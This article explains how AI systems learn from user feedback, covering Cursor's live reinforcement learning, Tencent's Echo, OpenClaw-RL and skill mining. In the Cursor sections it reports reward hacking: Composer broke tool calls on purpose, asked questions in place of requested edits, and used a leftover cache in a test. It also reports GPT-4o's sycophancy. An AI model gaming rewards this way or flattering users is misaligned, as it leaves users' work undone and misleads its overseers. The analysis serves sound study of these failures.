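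This is a good reason to distrust another of Liu and colleagues' results, in which an automatic judge preferred answers written without the complaint. It explains the WildBench scores less well, because they come from new requests with no earlier complaint to resolve. The check of whether a revision had fixed a real user's problem was also unreliable, with a kappa of only 0.24 against human annotators. Agreement was much higher (0.81) on errors the researchers had planted, and there too the complaints helped both models.

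*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to learn from a complaint without writing a second answer. In its example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, the model adds an explanation, and the user repeats that they wanted only yes or no. The method compares the probability that the model gives to each word of its answer with and without the complaint:

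signal = ln P(word | request, complaint, earlier words) − ln P(word | request, earlier words)

If the complaint cut the probability of a word in the explanation from 50 to 5 percent, the word's signal would be ln 0.1, or about −2.3, and training would make that word less likely. The word "yes" could keep a positive signal. This method can single out the part of an answer that the user objected to, whereas a preference pair marks the whole answer as worse. It doesn't solve the vegan recipe problem, because a personal wish changes the probabilities too.

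### What users change and keep

An edit is more informative than a complaint, because the user supplies the better version. If a support worker changes $48 to $54 in a draft, the old and new texts form a preference pair whose only difference is the corrected amount.

Tencent learns from edits to the code that its assistant, CodeBuddy, suggests as developers type. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, describe how the company turns them into training examples:

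1. Each request for a suggestion includes the code before and after the cursor. Echo uses these two blocks as markers and follows what the developer puts between them, whether they accept the suggestion, change it or ignore it.
2. When the developer moves to another file or alters one of the markers, Echo takes the code between them as the final version.
3. A language model trims this code to the part that the developer needed at the time of the request, often a single line.
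4. A model checks the result and removes faulty code, passwords and personal data. It also removes examples where the recorded code conflicts with its own view of whether the assistant should have suggested anything.
5. The team adjusts the mix. It cuts down on trivial completions, such as closing brackets, and in a set of 50,000 includes about one example where the right suggestion is nothing for every ten that contain code.

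Echo then trains the model to produce the final code. It ignores the suggestion that the developer rejected, although the two form a preference pair. Cursor, by contrast, uses live user reactions as training rewards.

At Tencent Cloud, the share of CodeBuddy's suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent over five months. Among outside users, the share was 25.0 percent with the old model and 37.6 percent with the new one. The internal figures compare different months, so other changes may have contributed to the rise. The similar result among outside users makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the habits of Tencent's own developers.

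The acceptance rate probably overstates the benefit. Inside Tencent it rose by 39 percent in relative terms, while the AI's share of all code rose only from 35.2 to 38.3 percent. If the number and length of suggestions had stayed the same, that share should have reached about 43 percent or more. The new model probably made fewer or shorter suggestions, which fits with its training on when to suggest nothing. Developers may well welcome that change, but it doesn't mean that the model writes more useful code.

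The final code isn't always good either. Echo records it when the developer moves on, which may be before they have run it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the code may be a temporary compromise, such as a workaround the developer intends to replace.

Whether to imitate the edited version or train on the pair depends on how thoroughly people edit. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows that such pairs fit the preference formula if users tend to change worse text into better text, and do so more often when the improvement is bigger. Text that still needs more editing then has a lower reward.

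They tested both approaches with a language model playing the user. A thorough editor corrected everything in a summary that didn't suit their taste, while a partial editor corrected only some of it. The figures show how much editing the thorough editor still had to do after training, relative to the length of the summary:

| Training method | Trained on thorough edits | Trained on partial edits |
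|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Imitation hardly helped when edits were partial, because the edited text still had many of the original faults. A pair implies only that the new text is better than the old, so it is still valid when the edit is incomplete. But models trained on pairs tended to repeat themselves, and when edits were thorough, they did worse than the untrained model. Using both methods worked best for summaries, though pairs alone did better for emails. If these results carry over to real users, Echo's approach makes sense when developers finish the code properly, but less so when they leave a quick fix.

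### Who reacts and who stays silent

Even if a company interprets every reaction correctly, the people who react may not be typical. Suppose the shop serves 1,000 customers and 90 percent are satisfied. Two percent of the satisfied customers write back to say thank you, and 10 percent of the dissatisfied ones complain:

| | Customers | Reaction rate | Reactions | Reactions divided by rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
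| Satisfied | 900 | 2% | 18 | 900 |
| Dissatisfied | 100 | 10% | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 28 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 28 reactions, or 64 percent, are positive. Dividing each group's reactions by its reaction rate restores the true figure of 90 percent. Each thank-you then stands for 50 customers and each complaint for 10.

The difficulty is that the shop doesn't know the rates. To calculate the rate for satisfied customers, it would have to know how many customers were satisfied, which is what it is trying to find out. If p and q are the two reaction rates, the shop knows only that

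18/p + 10/q = 1,000

Rates of 2 and 10 percent satisfy this equation, but so does a rate of 2.8 percent for both groups. In that case only 64 percent of customers would be satisfied, and the raw reactions would need no correction.

Reaction rates also depend on the task. People often copy a factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy a reply from a casual conversation, even if they enjoyed it. A reward model trained to treat every uncopied reply as a failure would learn to give casual conversation low scores.

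Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to correct for this by estimating two probabilities for each reply: s, that the user is satisfied, and a, that the user is inclined to react. A user copies the reply only if both are true. A silent user may be satisfied but not inclined to react, or may be dissatisfied, and the chance that they are satisfied is

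P(satisfied | silent) = s(1 − a) / (1 − sa)

If s is 0.8 and a is 0.3, this comes to 0.56/0.76, or about 74 percent. The method therefore counts the silent case as 74 percent positive, where a naive method would count it as entirely negative. It then updates its estimates of s and a from these shares and repeats the process.

Wang and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if the estimated shares are correct, but the shares are hard to estimate correctly. The data show only how often users copy a reply, which depends on the product of s and a. That product is 0.24 in the example. It would be the same if s were 0.3 and a were 0.8, but the chance that a silent user was satisfied would then be 8 percent instead of 74. Telling these cases apart requires assumptions about how s and a vary from one reply to another.

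The derivation also assumes that, for any given reply, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to react, which isn't true of the shop's customers. The method learns only from positive reactions, such as copying, so it doesn't use complaints.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three collections of rated replies by hiding the ratings and simulating which users would react. On one collection, UltraFeedback, a model that treated silence as dissatisfaction explained 15 percent of the variation in the true ratings. The new method explained 52 percent, and the best existing method 48 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from not treating silence as dissatisfaction, and several older methods don't treat it that way either. The simulation doesn't show how well the method works with real users, whose reaction rates may follow a different pattern.

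A company could also look for signals from users who leave no feedback. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse and eye movements of 59 paid participants while they read answers from two models side by side. Predictions from the text alone matched the participants' preferences about 55 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding mouse and eye movements raised this to 64 percent.

Leakage probably made that result too high, because the researchers used all their data, including the comparisons on which they later tested the predictions, to pick the 50 most informative measurements. When they used every measurement, accuracy was 61 percent. A website can record mouse movements from nearly every user who has a mouse, which would greatly reduce the bias from silent users. Chang and colleagues warn that companies might do this without asking.

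### Asking or inferring

The methods differ in what they cost, whom they cover and how they go wrong:

| | Staff compare drafts | Users' next messages | Users' edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 6 minutes of a worker's time per case, going by the medians | No extra work for users, but a model has to find and interpret the feedback | No extra work for users, but models have to trim and check the edits |
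| Coverage | More than 5,000 cases from 40 workers | Only users who write back | In principle every suggestion, or about 2.7 million a day at Tencent Cloud |
| Typical errors | Preferring style to substance, fatigue | Missed feedback, personal wishes, praise for harmful answers | Unfinished work, quick fixes |

Inferred preferences are so plentiful that a company can discard most of them. Dong and colleagues trained their main model on 50,000 examples, equivalent to less than 2 percent of one day's requests. But collecting more preferences doesn't correct a bias in them. With 100 times as many customers, the shop would receive 2,800 reactions, and 64 percent of them would still be positive.

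The shop can estimate the missing reaction rates from a small random sample of conversations. Suppose its staff review 400 conversations and judge that 90 percent of the customers got what they needed. The shop can then infer that about 2 percent of satisfied customers and 10 percent of dissatisfied ones react. Given sampling error, the true satisfaction rate could be between about 87 and 93 percent, so the reaction rate of dissatisfied customers could be between about 8 and 14 percent. The staff may also judge a conversation differently from the customer, who can be unhappy with a refusal that followed the policy.

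## Cursor's use of live user reactions as training rewards

Tencent's Echo collects developers' edits and trains a later model on them. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has cut this process to a few hours. It serves a version of its own coding model, Composer, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model's weights and releases the new version. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes this cycle. RL stands for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward.

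Cursor does most of its reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. It can simulate a developer's computer fairly accurately, but the developer is much harder to simulate. Live training avoids this problem by using real developers. However, the model can learn to raise its reward in ways that don't help the user, and Cursor found two cases of this.

### Turning reactions into rewards

Cursor first used live training for Tab, a smaller model that suggests the next edit as a developer types and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the developer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it is worth

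0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent.

After this training, Tab made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and developers accepted a 28 percent higher share of them. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changed for a given amount of use (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so almost all of the improvement came from showing developers fewer suggestions they didn't want.

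Composer's work is harder to score because a single reply can change many files. Cursor hasn't published the reward formula. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano said only that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or unhappy with the model's output.

In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures that Cursor uses to compare versions of its harness. The first is the share of the agent's code that is still in the project after a fixed time. For the second, a language model reads the user's next message for signs of whether the agent succeeded. The agent probably succeeded if the user moves on to another feature, and probably didn't if the user pastes in an error message. Composer's reward may well use similar signals, since Cursor reports the results of live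 training in much the same terms.

Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version and collects billions of tokens from its interactions with users.
2. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights.
4. The new version takes Cursor's evaluation suites.
5. If it shows no significant decline, Cursor releases it and begins collecting reactions to it.

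The whole cycle takes about five hours. This is possible because most users currently react within an hour of a suggested edit.

Cursor's main evaluation suite is CursorBench. According to Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, the company builds it from its own engineers' sessions by tracing finished code back to the request that produced it, much as Meta does. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further tests of how the model handles ambiguous requests, interruptions and questions that need an answer but no edit.

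### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor uses a policy gradient, a standard method of reinforcement learning. It estimates how to change the weights from

direction of change = average of [r × ∇ ln π(a | s)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action the model took, r is the reward and π(a | s) is the probability the model gave that action. ∇ stands for the change in the weights that would raise this probability fastest. Actions with positive rewards become more likely and those with negative rewards less likely.

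The average has to cover actions the current model takes. After one update, the recorded actions are off-policy, meaning they came from an earlier version of the model, and reweighting them is unreliable for long runs.

Old data can also push a useful change too far. Suppose users like explanations of about 100 words and the current version writes 300. Users react better to its shorter replies, so training shortens them. If the team kept training on the same reactions, the replies could shrink well below 100 words, because the old data contains no 20-word replies for users to complain about. Fresh data would include complaints about replies that were too short.

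Even fresh reactions are noisy rewards, partly because the model gets only one attempt at each user's request. In a simulation, it can attempt the same task 16 times. If four attempts earn +1 and 12 earn −1, the average is −0.5, so training can treat each success as 1.5 better than expected and each failure as only 0.5 worse. With a single live attempt, there is no such average, so failing a nearly impossible request looks as bad as failing an easy one. Cursor therefore needs a very large batch of reactions for each update.

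Another reason Cassano calls live training "pretty inefficient" is that expensive processors sit idle while Cursor waits for reactions to the newest version. The model also has to be good before live training starts, since people who dislike it will stop using it and provide no feedback. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation and uses live reactions to refine the model. Cassano expects the cycle to lengthen again as agents take on longer tasks, because users will take longer to see and judge the finished work.

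### What live training achieved

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. With live training, the agent's edits persisted in the code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3 percent.

Cursor reported these figures itself, without error ranges, the number of users or the test duration. It also doesn't say whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points. If they are relative, they are small: for example, a persistence rate of 60 percent would rise to 61.4 percent, and a dissatisfaction rate of 10 percent would fall to 9.7 percent. Detecting changes of that size reliably would take about 20,000 independent edits and 140,000 independent conversations on each version (for 80 percent power at the 5 percent level). Cursor probably has enough traffic for that, so the changes may well be real,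 but outsiders can't check.

The test results are also weaker evidence of quality if they come from the same user reactions as the rewards, because the model would then have been trained to improve those results. An independent measure, such as the number of bugs found a month later, would be more convincing.

Cursor's later models have improved much more on its benchmark, but those gains can't be credited to live training. Composer 2 scored 61.3 percent on CursorBench, compared with 44.2 percent for Composer 1.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* attributes its performance to further training on code and to reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, scored 63.2 percent, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

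Neither Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* nor its *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, mentions live training or gives new A/B results. Cursor and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 together on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor, some of them from developers' interactions with agents. The training data also accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's own code. CursorBench draws on that code, so Cursor left the benchmark out of its published comparison. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, as Cursor (2026) announced in *Cursor is now a part of SpaceX*.

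### Broken tool calls

Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, such as calls to a tool that doesn't exist. Composer then began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for doing so.

Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1 and the model has a 20 percent chance of success. Trying the task is worth

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

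A discarded call is worth 0, so with these rewards, breaking the call is the better choice on any task with less than a 50 percent chance of success.

A model can learn a behaviour that never appears in its training data. Suppose that on some hard task the model makes a real attempt 95 percent of the time and a broken call 5 percent of the time. Only the attempts enter the training data, and because their average reward is −0.6, training makes them less likely. The probabilities must add up to 1, so broken calls become more likely. This arithmetic would produce the same result even if the model had no plan, although Jackson and colleagues describe the model as breaking calls deliberately.

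Cursor's fix was to keep the broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, a real attempt has a higher expected reward whenever it has any chance of success. At −0.5, breaking the call would still be better on tasks with less than a 25 percent chance of success. Cursor doesn't report the penalty it chose.

Any rule for cleaning the data can have this effect if the model's behaviour determines which examples are kept. For instance, dropping runs that crash or time out rewards the model for crashing or timing out on hard tasks.

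### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes. The model learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, because developers' requests are often ambiguous. But nothing in the reward eventually made asking another question worse than editing, and the model edited less and less.

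The cause resembles the rule that worked well for Tab, which gets a reward of 0 when it shows nothing. That reward is sensible for Tab because the developer hasn't asked for a suggestion, but it is too generous for Composer when it doesn't do the work a user has asked for.

Cursor noticed the fall in edits through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised, but it doesn't explain the change. One possible solution is to give a question the reward that the task eventually earns, minus a small penalty for taking the user's time. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the penalty is 0.1. If a question raises the chance of success from 20 to 70 percent, asking has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, compared with −0.6 for editing at once. If it raises the chance only from 90 to 92 percent, the expected reward is 0.74 for asking and 0.8 for editing at once, so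 the model should edit without asking.

This exploit can also make an A/B test look better than it should. Take 100 requests, of which 60 are easy and 40 are hard. Users keep 90 percent of the edits on easy requests and 50 percent of those on hard ones. A new version then asks questions on half of the hard requests and makes no edit:

| | Edits made | Edits kept | Share of edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
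| Old version edits every time | 100 | 74 | 74% |
| New version avoids 20 hard edits | 80 | 64 | 80% |

The share of edits kept rises by 6 points even though the agent does less useful work. Cursor's reported rise of 2.28 percent would therefore mean more if the company had also published how often each version made edits during the test.

### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any step from data collection to scoring can contain a mistake. But they argue that cheating is harder to sustain than in a simulation, where it just earns a higher score, because real users want their work done and will object. Each exploit then works like a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

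That last step assumes what Cursor needs to show. In both exploits, the reward failed to reflect what users wanted. The broken calls may have annoyed users, but Cursor had discarded those examples. Users may also have been tired of answering questions, but the reward did not account for that. Engineers found the fall in edits by monitoring the edit rate, which they could also do in a simulation.

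During Composer 2's simulated training, the model began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at one point it used no tool except the terminal. Cursor noticed these habits and added rewards to discourage them. In a simulated task for Composer 2.5, the model had to rebuild a deleted function, and it recovered the function's signature from a leftover cache file. Automatic monitoring helped Cursor find this.

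The argument is stronger for exploits that depend on the simulation. Real developers don't delete a working function and leave its outline in a cache to create a test. Cassano also says that models can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one and try tricks that work only in the simulation. Live training removes this problem because the model receives its rewards in the conditions where it will be used.

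However, users can only object to what they notice. A developer will notice immediately if the agent asks a fifth question, but may take months to discover a security flaw, long after a five-hour cycle has ended. A confident claim that all tests pass could also satisfy a user who doesn't check.

The evaluation suite offers some protection, but it can miss a slow decline spread over frequent releases. Suppose each version edits 0.5 percent less often than the one before, a change too small to block a release. At four releases a day, the edit rate after 30 days would be 0.995¹²⁰, or about 55 percent, of its original level. A team can detect this by comparing each candidate with a fixed older version as well as the latest one. According to Jain, Cursor also watches several measures of live use and looks for consistent movement among them. This makes an exploit of one measure easier to notice.

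### Flattery in GPT-4o

Cursor's exploits worked against users' wishes, but rewards from users can also fail when a model gives people what they like. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

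A simple example shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the main reward favours an honest reply over a flattering one by 0.1, while users' ratings favour the flattering reply by 0.3. If the ratings have a weight of w and the main reward has a weight of 1 − w, the honest reply's advantage is

0.1(1 − w) − 0.3w = 0.1 − 0.4w

The honest reply wins as long as w is below 0.25. If two changes each moved 15 percent of the weight to signals that favour flattery this much, either change alone would leave the honest reply ahead, but both together would make the flattering reply win. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, so how much the ratings contributed to the flattery is unknown.

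OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Results on stored prompts generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. That test had the same weakness as the ratings, because people who enjoy flattery will also prefer a flattering model in a trial. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

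The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It later added that it would test for sycophancy before releases and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results looked good.

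Cursor retrains its model on live reactions every few hours, whereas OpenAI describes adding ratings to the rewards for a conventional update. Cursor also checks whether code survives in a project, which is better evidence than a rating. A developer can run the code, while someone who asks for personal advice may never find out whether it was good.

But a five-hour cycle leaves little time for the kind of hands-on testing that caught the problem at OpenAI. In the two days OpenAI spent watching the new model, Cursor could release nine more versions, each trained on reactions to the one before. If users responded well to a fault, each of these updates could make it worse.

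### Scores and corrections in OpenClaw-RL

A single reward also doesn't show what the model should have done. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system, released in March, that tries to recover this information. After each of an agent's actions, the system extracts a score and, where possible, a correction from whatever comes next, such as a user's reply, a tool's result or an error message.

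A language model reads the action and what followed, then grades the action +1, 0 or −1. If the next message also explains how to improve, the grader condenses the explanation into a hint. "Thanks, looks good" produces only a score. In the invented shop's refund case, the customer's objection that the order cost $54 might produce a score of −1 and the hint "include the delivery charge for damaged goods".

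The system then compares the model's word probabilities with and without the hint, much as *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* does with the complaint itself. OpenClaw-RL looks at the four words the model considered most likely at each point, and not only at the word it wrote. For each word v, the strength of the correction is

A(v) = w(v) × [ln P(v | request, hint) − ln P(v | request)]

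Here w(v) is the word's original share of the probability among those four, and the system keeps the difference in brackets between −1 and 1.

To simplify, suppose the model was considering only two amounts for the refund:

| Amount | Probability without hint | Probability with hint | Difference after the limit | Weight | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $48 | 0.70 | 0.10 | −1 | 0.78 | −0.78 |
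| $54 | 0.20 | 0.85 | +1 | 0.22 | +0.22 |

Training makes $48 less likely and $54 more likely. The raw differences are −1.95 and 1.45, and some real ones are far more extreme. The limit matters because large differences can destabilise training. For the same reason, the system generates three possible hints and uses the one that changes the model's most likely words the least.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on simulated users. A 32-billion-parameter model played a student who wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher who wanted warm feedback. The tasks came from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Each session began with a message that didn't mention the user's preference, so the agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, had to rely on what it had learned in earlier sessions.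 The agent reached the target when its first reply satisfied the user in three sessions in a row.

The researchers compared OpenClaw-RL with two memory systems, Mem0 and Cognee, which store information for the agent to read later and leave its weights unchanged. The table gives the average number of sessions each method needed, over five trials:

| | Score and correction | Score only | Correction only | Mem0 | Cognee |
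|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model shared by three users | 10.3 | 14.1 | 29.7 | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| A separate model for each user | 15.0 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

Using scores and corrections together clearly beat using either alone. But when each user had a separate model, the full method was no faster than the memory systems, which are much simpler to run. It was faster only when the three users shared a model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three users' preferences are related, but a shared model also learns from everyone's sessions, so it has trained on about 30 after ten sessions per user.

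Three good replies in a row is also a fairly easy target. An untrained agent that satisfied a user half the time by chance would reach it after 14 sessions on average, and one that succeeded 20 percent of the time would need 155. The comparison doesn't include an untrained model, so it is hard to tell how much of each result comes from learning. The preferences were also simple enough to check by counting words or looking for bold text, while real users' wishes are rarely so clear.

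In a test with a 32-billion-parameter agent, the full method took about 12.5 sessions, compared with 15.8 for scores alone. Choosing hints at random took 16.1 sessions, which was no better than using scores alone.

Wang and colleagues also trained agents on more conventional tasks and found that it helped to score each step as well as the final result. An agent that used tools to solve mathematics problems improved from 0.19 to 0.25, and one that operated a computer through its screen improved from 0.31 to 0.33. They tested the screen agent on tasks from its training set, so its result doesn't show that it could handle new ones.

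Cursor used a similar form of correction for Composer 2.5, but applied it during the model's main training and didn't take the hints from users' messages. For example, if the model called a tool that didn't exist, the system inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and trained the model towards the probabilities it produced with the reminder in place. A long run can contain hundreds of calls, so one such error would barely affect the final reward. Cursor doesn't report how much of Composer 2.5's improvement came from these hints.

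OpenClaw-RL could have some of the same problems as Cursor's training. If the grader scores a clarifying question 0 and a failed attempt −1, the agent again has an incentive to ask questions instead of doing the work. Wang and colleagues also warn that a model trained on personal use may absorb private information, which would make it a target for attackers, and that users may give false or malicious feedback. For example, the shop owes only $48 to a customer who no longer wants a kettle. If such customers objected anyway and the grader treated their complaints as valid, training would teach the agent to pay $54 to anyone who complained.

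## An experiment on mining skills with and without outcome labels

Training on user feedback changes a model's weights, and nobody can read the weights to see what the model has learned. A skill puts the lesson in a text file that a team can inspect, correct or delete. Mining a skill means having a model write it from traces instead of asking an expert to write it. But a model that can't tell good runs from bad ones may copy mistakes, such as the invented shop's $48 refund for a cracked kettle, into the skill.

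Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues at MIT and Microsoft mined skills from the same traces with and without outcome labels, then compared how well an agent worked with each set of skills (*Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*, 2026). Despite the paper's title, the traces come from benchmark runs that imitate production, not from real users. Hiding the labels lowered the pass rate by 3.1 percentage points on support tasks but made no clear difference on professional tasks.

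### From Voyager to Trace2Skill

*Voyager* (2023) introduced an agent that plays Minecraft and builds a library of short programs for tasks it has mastered. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), a critic checks each attempt. The library keeps only successful programs, and the agent retries failed tasks with the critic's feedback.

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to websites and stored the routines as text. A model extracts steps that recur across tasks and replaces details with placeholders, such as a product-name placeholder for "dry cat food". Another model judges each run, and only apparent successes produce new routines. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks, GPT-4 succeeded on 35.5 percent of tasks with this method, compared with 23.5 percent for the best earlier agent that had no human-written routines. Many of these tasks share a template,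 which makes a stored routine unusually useful. But when the researchers kept only one task per template, their agent still scored 33.2 percent, against 20.5 percent for a version of the earlier agent.

*Trace2Skill*, released in March 2026, pools lessons from many traces in three steps:

1. An agent attempts a set of tasks, and a grader labels each run as a success or a failure.
2. Analysts, which are copies of the same model, each read one trace and propose a change to the skill. For a successful run, the analyst looks for behaviour worth repeating. For a failed run, it can open the agent's files, compare them with the correct answer and test a fix. It discards failures that it can't explain.
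3. The model merges the proposals in small groups, then merges the results until one remains. Each merge removes duplicates, settles conflicts and favours lessons that recur across traces.

Merging n proposals into one, in groups of up to B, takes log n / log B rounds, rounded up. One experiment produced 323 proposals, which groups of eight would reduce to 41, then 6, then 1. Four procedures dominated the result, each supported by 16 to 55 percent of the proposals. One was to recalculate a spreadsheet's formulas after editing it and read back the results.

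The method worked well on 200 held-out spreadsheet tasks. A Qwen model with 122 billion parameters solved 27.7 percent without a skill, 48.3 percent with a skill written by Anthropic's staff, and 69.8 percent after Trace2Skill had revised that skill. Anthropic's version lowered a smaller Qwen model's score from 19.0 to 9.7 percent, while a revised version raised it to 29.7 percent. Pooling took about 3 minutes, compared with 60 for editing the skill after every trace. The revised skills often helped with other kinds of tasks, but one that drew only on successes lowered the larger model's score on questions about tables by 10 points compared with Anthropic's original.

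In all these systems, a model decides each step when it uses a skill. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) instead turns successful traces into a graph run by ordinary software, which calls a model only where the graph requires one.

Trace2Skill also needs a reliable verdict on every run, and its analysts need the correct answers. A company seldom has either for its users' requests, and privacy rules may prevent it from grading them at scale. Kang and colleagues wanted to imitate this situation.

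### Imitating production with benchmark runs

The researchers evaluated 514 of the 516 support tasks in the first benchmark, ThinkingBox-Bench. The tasks cover IT support at an online bank, a consulting firm's helpdesk, car insurance, online retail and hotel bookings. A language model plays the customer or employee, and the agent passes only if the final records match the expected ones. The second benchmark, APEX-Agents, has 480 tasks in investment banking, law and management consulting, such as writing a legal memo. GPT-5.4 carried out the tasks and wrote the skills.

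The agent first attempted each task ten times without a skill. From these runs, Kang and colleagues prepared three kinds of evidence:

- **Successes only.** Five successful runs from each task that the agent had passed at least eight times out of ten.
- **Labelled mix.** Three successful and two failed runs from each task that it had passed three to seven times, with the outcomes shown.
- **Unlabelled mix.** The same runs as in the labelled mix, with the outcomes hidden.

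Each skill drew on at most ten tasks, and therefore at most 50 traces. The model wrote skills in two forms, workflows and ontologies. A workflow is an ordered list of steps, like the invented shop's refund skill. An ontology describes the things involved, their possible states and the rules that apply, but leaves the order of work to the agent. For refunds, an ontology would record that an order has a price and a delivery charge, that the shop refunds both if the goods are damaged, and that it can't refund the same order twice.

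To avoid testing a skill on the tasks it was mined from, the researchers divided the tasks into five groups, called folds. They mined skills from four folds and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every fold. The folds contain similar kinds of request, so the results measure how a skill handles new cases of familiar work. The main experiment had 29,820 runs with skills, covering three kinds of evidence, two forms and five attempts at each task.

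### Small gains on average

The table gives the change in pass rate compared with no skill, in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals:

| Skill | Support tasks | Professional tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate without a skill | 48.9% | 26.6% |
| Workflow, successes only | +2.4 (0.2 to 4.5) | +1.1 (−0.3 to 2.5) |
| Workflow, labelled mix | +3.8 (1.5 to 6.1) | +0.4 (−1.0 to 1.8) |
| Workflow, unlabelled mix | +1.0 (−1.2 to 3.1) | +0.4 (−0.8 to 1.6) |
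| Ontology, successes only | −0.5 (−2.6 to 1.5) | +1.6 (0.2 to 3.0) |
| Ontology, labelled mix | +2.9 (0.6 to 5.2) | +1.5 (0.1 to 3.0) |
| Ontology, unlabelled mix | −0.4 (−2.4 to 1.5) | +0.9 (−0.6 to 2.4) |

The best result, 3.8 points, is about one more success in every 26 support tasks. Five of the 12 intervals lie entirely above zero, but testing several skills at once makes false positives more likely. If six useless skills each had a 5 percent chance of seeming to have an effect in independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent.

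Holm's correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest of six p-values by six, the next by five, and so on. After the correction, the smallest p-value for the gains on professional tasks is 0.16, so none of them is significant. Kang and colleagues don't report corrected values for the support averages, but the intervals imply about 0.007 for the gain of 3.8 points, 0.07 for 2.9 and 0.11 for 2.4. Only the gain of 3.8 points, from the labelled mix's workflow, would remain significant.

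The results in individual domains vary more. Workflows from the labelled mix raised the pass rate by 7.3 points in the bank's IT support and 7.1 in retail. In three cases, the skills appeared to do harm:

| Domain | Skill | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting helpdesk | Workflow, unlabelled mix | −3.6 | −6.7 to −0.4 |
| Hotel bookings | Ontology, successes only | −4.4 | −8.7 to −0.4 |
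| Investment banking | Workflow, successes only | −2.2 | −4.3 to −0.1 |

Eight domains and six skills give 48 such comparisons. Six showed apparent gains and three showed apparent losses, while chance alone would produce about 1.2 of each. Within the five support domains, no loss remains significant after the correction. The strongest gain, 7.0 points on car insurance workflows with the skill from the unlabelled mix, is borderline, with a p-value of 0.0501 or 0.046 depending on the test. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that some mined skills help with support work, but little evidence of where they help.

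The intervals don't account for two further uncertainties. The model wrote each skill only once, and a second attempt from the same traces might have been better or worse. Most of the runs without skills were also older than the runs with them, and the hosted model may have changed in between. In a pilot on 24 consulting helpdesk tasks, earlier runs without a skill passed 33.8 percent of the time and a new one only 25.8 percent. A similar drop in the main experiment would make skills look worse than they are, and could explain the whole loss on the helpdesk.

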